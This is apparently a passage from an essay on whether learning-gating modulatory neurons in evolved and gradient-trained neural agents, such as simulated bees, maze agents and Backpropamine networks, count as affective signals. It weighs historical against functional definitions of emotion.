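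Another answer refers to the agent's survival. *Artificial Emotion* describes iCub robots with battery sensors that move more cautiously as their power runs down, and likens this behaviour to anxiety. The survey rates such signals as "early", meaning they exist only as prototypes from single laboratories. It rates artificial bodily needs that drive self-preserving behaviour as "absent". The second rating seems too strict if simple simulations count, because Parisi's robots sensed hunger, thirst and injury, and Parussel's agents had to maintain their energy and water.

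The two answers give different results for the simulated bees. A bee's behaviour aims at nectar, so an empty flower is bad relative to that aim. But the bee has no store of energy and cannot starve, so if only threats to an agent's body or survival count, nothing is good or bad for the bee, however well one of its neurons measures nectar.

The table uses the more generous answer, based on goals:

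| Signal | Regulates learning? | Distinguishes good from bad? | Directly affects current behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning-rate schedule | yes | no | no |
| Hilpert and colleagues' teaching signal | no | no | no |
| Arnold and colleagues' modulatory projections | yes | no evidence that they do | no |
| 2007 bee's gate | yes | hardly | no |
| Maze agent's modulatory neuron | yes | responds to small rewards, but also to junctions | no |
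| Neuron P in the 2002 bees | supplies the error but not the gate | yes | yes |
| Parisi's emotional circuit | no | responds to danger | yes |

On these criteria, regulating learning is neither enough to make a signal affective nor necessary. The modulatory neurons are weak candidates, and neuron P is a better one even though it is not a modulator. P's output can be positive or negative and varies in strength, and it makes the bee keep heading for colours that have yielded a lot of nectar. But these bees seek only nectar, so P never helps them choose between food and safety or rest, a choice that Parisi's robots do face.

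## What does it add that the modulator evolved?

Criteria such as Williams's concern what a state does, not where it came from, so an evolved signal and an exact copy designed by an engineer would either both meet them or both fail. An evolved origin might still be evidence that the signal is useful, because selection kept it, and might explain why the agent has it. And if emotions are defined by the function that selection favoured them for, a signal might need the right evolutionary history to count as one.

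A similar gate that did not evolve makes these possibilities easier to judge.

### A gate trained by gradient descent

In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) used gradient descent, the standard way of training large networks, to train networks with gated plasticity. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Evolution has to find such directions by trying random changes.

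In these networks, each plastic connection has an inborn weight w and a learned part H:

weight = w + α × H

change in H = M × pre × post

M, the gate, is one of the network's outputs and can take any value between −1 and 1. The program sets H to zero at the start of each life and keeps it between −1 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts w and α between lives, as evolution adjusts a genome. Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5 and H is 0.4, so the weight is 0.4. If pre is 1, post is 0.5 and M is 0.6, H rises to 0.7 and the weight to 0.55. If M is −0.6 instead, H falls to 0.1 and the weight to 0.25.

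In a second version, each connection keeps a fading record of recent joint activity, and M determines how much of that record becomes a lasting change. This lets M act on events that have just ended, as dopamine does in animals within about a second of the event.

One task resembles an animal learning experiment. At the start of each life, the program generates four random patterns of 20 bits and makes one of them the target. On each trial, the agent sees two patterns and must report whether the target was among them. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A life has about 15 trials. Over ten runs, the gated networks learned the task, while networks with ungated plasticity or fixed weights did not. When Miconi and colleagues used four simple patterns that never changed, the ungated plastic networks learned too, though more slowly. The benefit of a trained gate therefore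 depends on the task. The same was true of evolved gates, which helped far more in the double maze than in the single one.

The trained gates, like the evolved ones, also have no fixed sign. In one run, M tended to become negative after a positive reward and positive after a negative one, while in another run it tended to do the opposite. Both networks performed very well.

### What differs besides the origin

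Miconi and colleagues also trained agents to find a hidden reward in a small grid maze. These agents and the maze agents of Soltoggio and colleagues both receive reward as an input, and in both the gate affects only plasticity. But they differ in much more than how they came about:

| | Evolved maze agents (2008) | Backpropamine maze agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | a separate value for each neuron | one value for the whole network |
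| Source of the gate | modulatory neurons that mutation adds or deletes | one output that the designers put in |
| Network | a few neurons, with evolved wiring | 100 recurrent neurons, in a fixed layout |
| Learning rule | the same five coefficients for every connection | Hebb's term only, with a separate α for each connection |
| Search | selection for total reward, minus penalties | A2C, which uses gradients |
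| Location of the reward | moves during the agent's life | stays the same during the agent's life |

The last row matters a good deal. When a Backpropamine agent finds the reward, the program moves the agent to a random square but leaves the reward where it was, so the agent has to learn one location and never unlearn it. A difference between the two kinds of gate could come from this, or from something in another row, rather than from evolution.

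Schmidgall provides a closer match. Damaged four-legged robots walked better when an evolutionary method had tuned their modulated network than when a gradient-based method had tuned the same network. However, no robot had offspring in the usual sense. The program kept a single set of parameters, tried many random variations of it, and moved the set towards the variations that had earned more reward.

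This is close to gradient descent. Suppose that adding 0.1 to a parameter gives a reward of 12 and subtracting 0.1 gives 8. Reward rises by 4 over 0.2, so the slope is 20. Schmidgall's formula produces this number, and the program then changes the parameter in proportion to it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of climbing a slope, one of which estimates the slope by trial.

Simpler kinds of evolution have a similar connection to training. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a single network whose weights mutate at random. The program always keeps a mutation that lowers the error, and keeps one that raises the error by U with probability exp(−βU), where β sets how strict the selection is. They proved that when mutations are very small, the average result is the same as gradient descent's.

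Suppose β is 1, the error rises by 2 for each unit increase in a certain weight, and each mutation adds or subtracts 0.1. The program always keeps a subtraction. An addition raises the error by 0.2, so the program keeps it about 82% of the time. On average the weight falls by about 0.009 per mutation. Gradient descent at the matching learning rate, 0.005, would lower it by 0.01.

The proof shows that "evolved" and "trained" are not sharply different categories when the search only tunes weights. If an evolved origin has special significance, it has to come from something more specific than random mutation followed by selection. The proof does not cover populations of interacting networks or mutations that change a network's structure, so it does not show that the evolution of the 2007 bees or the 2008 maze agents was equivalent to gradient descent.

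### What selection shows about usefulness

Modulatory neurons survived in the double maze even when mutation could delete them but not replace them. This is good evidence that they helped those agents collect reward. But we can get the same kind of evidence about a trained gate by comparing networks with and without it.

Miconi and colleagues also made this comparison on a task without rewards. They trained networks to predict the next word in a text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better. The standard network averaged 104.26, a network with ungated plasticity 103.80, and one with gated plasticity 102.65. The differences are small, but each was statistically reliable over 16 runs. A gate can therefore be useful in a system that isn't seeking anything, so its usefulness is not evidence that it is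 affective.

Unlike a trained gate, an evolved gate shows that selection among random variations can produce a useful gate without anyone calculating gradients. This is relevant to animals because natural selection works without calculated gradients too. How strong this evidence is depends on how much of the gate was in place before evolution began.

### What the experimenters supplied

A good deal was in place:

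| | 2002 bees | 2007 bees | 2008 maze agents | Arnold and colleagues' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the gate | on/off, from a short list | multiplies the weight change | multiplies the weight change | sets the size of a step towards a target weight |
| Modulatory neurons at the start | none | two | one | none; mutation adds projections instead |
| Reward input | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fitness | average nectar | total nectar | total reward, minus penalties | average reward |
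| Mutations | random | random | random | partly guided by gradients |

The experimenters wrote the multiplication into the learning rule, so gating did not evolve from ordinary neurons in any of these experiments. Evolution determined when the gate opened and what opened it. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how agents come to use a gate, but not about how gating arose in brains.

In 2007, Soltoggio and colleagues reported that all 225 of the successful networks they examined had at least one modulatory neuron. But in those bees an unmodulated connection never changed, so a bee without a modulatory neuron would have had no plasticity. The finding therefore shows that the bees relied on plasticity, but not that gated plasticity was better than ungated plasticity.

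The experimenters helped evolution even more by supplying the reward input. In the 2007 study, a bee's reward input, summed over its 300 landings, exactly equals its fitness. No animal has a sense that measures its reproductive success. Sweetness and pain are at best rough guides to it, and natural selection had to establish which sensations would serve as guides. The bee experimenters settled this in advance by providing a signal that measured what they were selecting for. Niv and colleagues went further and fixed the weight of the reward connection at 1, so evolution could remove the connection but could not make nectar count negatively.

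This matters for affect because emotions are interesting partly because they treat some things as good and others as bad. The agents evolved ways to use a measure of goodness that their designers had given them. The image-guided agents of Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they had to evolve the ability to recognise a sign of success. The 2008 maze agents also lost fitness when they crashed, but no input signalled the loss, so they had to evolve an inborn tendency to avoid crashing.

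Arnold and colleagues withheld the reward from their modulatory projections, but the reward still shaped them through fitness and guided mutations. In some guided mutations, the program changed a projection by gradient descent, training on the parent's activity in 48 of its 64 lives and using the other 16 to decide when to stop. Other guided mutations moved the inborn weights towards the average of the parent's learned weights. The resulting modulators are therefore partly evolved and partly trained.

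### How independent are repeated runs?

All the runs in a study share the same type of genome, inputs, learning rule and task, so when 45 of 50 evolve learning, they are not 45 independent discoveries. Their agreement shows that this particular search reliably leads to a certain solution, but not that a search set up differently would find the same one.

The 2002 bees are the clearest example of this problem. All five successful runs evolved an architecture like that of the hand-built bee, but the framework allowed only one kind of success, so the results had little room to differ. Their similarity would be much more informative if several different designs could have worked.

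Montague's group had modelled neuron P on a bee neuron that responds similarly to dopamine neurons, so P's likeness to dopamine neurons is not an independent discovery either. Niv and colleagues advise caution in relating such an abstract model to the brain.

The 2007 study is a useful check because it used the same kind of bee and field but let evolution build the network. Every successful bee in 2002 had depended on the colour-change inputs. Those inputs were still available in 2007, but only about a tenth of the new networks used them. So at least part of the agreement among the 2002 bees must have come from the framework.

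In both studies, the weights change most when the bee lands. The experimenters helped here too, because Soltoggio and colleagues added the landing signal specifically so that a network could detect when a reward was due and whether there was a prediction error. In about three quarters of the 225 networks, the signal excited both kinds of neuron. These networks come from only 45 runs, so there are at most 45 independent cases. That is still enough to support the modest conclusion that evolution tends to connect a landing signal to a ready-made gate when both are provided.

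Designs varied even more across the maze runs. Soltoggio and colleagues found that networks that performed equally well differed considerably in wiring, number of neurons and learning rule, and they saw no obvious link between a network's structure and its score. The trained gates of Miconi and colleagues varied just as much from run to run. Neither evolution nor training seems to favour one particular circuit, let alone one resembling a dopamine system.

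### Why the signal is there

An evolutionary history can also explain a signal, but here selection explains only how the bee uses the modulator. The recorded 2007 bee has a neuron that multiplies weight changes because the experimenters included such neurons in the genome. That neuron falls silent over grey ground and its activity peaks at landing, probably because bees with this wiring collected more nectar than their rivals.

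The trained gate can be explained in the same way as the evolved modulator. Miconi and colleagues provided the output M, and M responds to events as it does because earlier adjustments in that direction increased reward. They say gradient-based training could replace evolution in the outermost loop of learning, which makes sense if both explain M's responses in the same way.

To explain a feature by selection, one also needs to know which of its effects selection favoured, because a feature can evolve without being favoured for its own sake. Modulatory neurons became common in the double maze even where they had no effect, because mutation kept inserting and copying them. The 2002 bees evolved to avoid risk only as a side effect of learning fast.

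The same question determines whether an evolutionary explanation supports an affective reading of the bee's gate. The best available explanation for why the gate evolved is that it let the bee learn when there was something to learn and protected its weights when there was not. This explanation does not require the gate to register whether the bee was doing well or badly. If a modulator had spread because it tracked how well an agent was doing and adjusted the agent's behaviour accordingly, the explanation would include something like mood.

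### Can history make a signal an emotion?

Many philosophers define biological functions by history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because that is why hearts evolved. Hearts also make a noise, but that is not why they evolved. Teleosemantics extends this approach to mental representation by explaining what a state represents by its function.

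One could define emotions by their history in the same way. Fear, for example, might be a state that spread because it got animals out of danger. On this definition, the alarm circuit in Parisi's robots would be a reasonable candidate, since evolution tuned it in robots that a predator could kill. An identical circuit wired by an engineer would not qualify. The bee's gate did evolve, but it would not qualify either, because selection favoured it for controlling when the bee learns.

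The case for neuron P is somewhat stronger. Every bee had a P, so selection never acted on whether a bee had one. But selection did favour the connections that make P's output show whether a flower was better or worse than expected, which is closer to an evaluation.

Histories other than evolution could also give a modulator a function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which three processes can determine what counts as success for a system: natural selection, contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Feedback shaped the trained gate of Miconi and colleagues, so on this account there is as much reason to assign a function to it as to an evolved gate. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) describes an influential and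 even broader approach, on which a thing's function is what it is designed to do. The paper adds that functions can change, as happened to a product first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. By the same reasoning, a gate that evolved to control learning could later acquire a mood-like function if selection began to favour it for that.

Philosophers also disagree about whether selection inside a computer can create real functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that it can, because training is a form of artificial selection that gives a pattern of weights the function of reducing the error. This argument about language models applies at least as well to the simulated bees, since the program copied some genomes more often than others because of how the bees behaved. However, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it unclear whether trained models undergo the relevant kind of selection,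 and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) questions whether learning to predict text can produce functions that concern the world beyond the text. A similar doubt applies to the bees, because their nectar is a number that feeds nothing and matters only because the experimenters chose to add it up. A defender could reply that dog breeders also choose what to select for, and herding is still a real function of a sheepdog's instincts. The doubt seems stronger against the claim that the gate's function has to do with food than against the claim that it has any function.

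### The case for ignoring history

Arbib and Fellous define emotion by what it does and explicitly leave out evolutionary history. Robots did not evolve biologically, so a historical requirement could rule out robot emotions without any examination of robots themselves. They want to extract "brain operating principles" that hold whatever a system is made of, and then ask whether a given robot works by them.

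The strongest argument for this position uses exact copies. Soltoggio and colleagues published the ten starting weights of the recorded 2007 bee and the seven numbers that set its learning and turning rules. Anyone can copy these 17 numbers into a program that follows the published equations, and the new bee will learn as the evolved one does. Disabling its modulatory neuron will also have the same effect. This bee could be said to inherit its functions from the evolved bee, because someone copied the numbers, but that would not be true of a bee whose 17 numbers happened to come from a random number generator. That bee would have no ancestors and no training, yet no experiment on the bee itself could distinguish it from the other two.

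The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman raises the same problem for people. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. If functions depend on evolutionary history, none of Swampman's organs has a function and none of its thoughts is about anything, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls "an arguably bad result". Under a history-based definition of emotion, Swampman also could not be afraid, even while running from a bear with a pounding heart. People recognised fear in one another long before they knew about natural selection, so the ordinary concept of fear does not seem to depend on it.

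Defenders of the historical view can answer that history provides a standard for when something goes wrong. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, so doctors call it a failing heart. Emotions can also misfire, as in Arbib and Fellous's example of a driver's anger in traffic, which has no apparent use. On a historical view it is still anger, because it belongs to a kind of state that helped ancestors in other situations. A definition based only on present usefulness would have trouble explaining why it counts as anger.

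But Arbib and Fellous do not define emotion by whether it is useful now. They allow that an emotion can do harm by committing an agent too quickly, and we can observe this in a robot without knowing anything about its ancestors. The driver's anger counts as anger because of how it organises behaviour, whether or not it helps.

This makes the history-free view better for classifying signals in simulated agents, where researchers can inspect every weight and copy any network. A signal's evolutionary history is still useful evidence of what the signal is for, particularly when the network is too complex to understand by inspection. The two views would disagree about a hand-wired duplicate of Parisi's alarm circuit, which would work like the original but would not have evolved. They agree about the bee's gate, because it doesn't do what emotions do and didn't evolve to do it.
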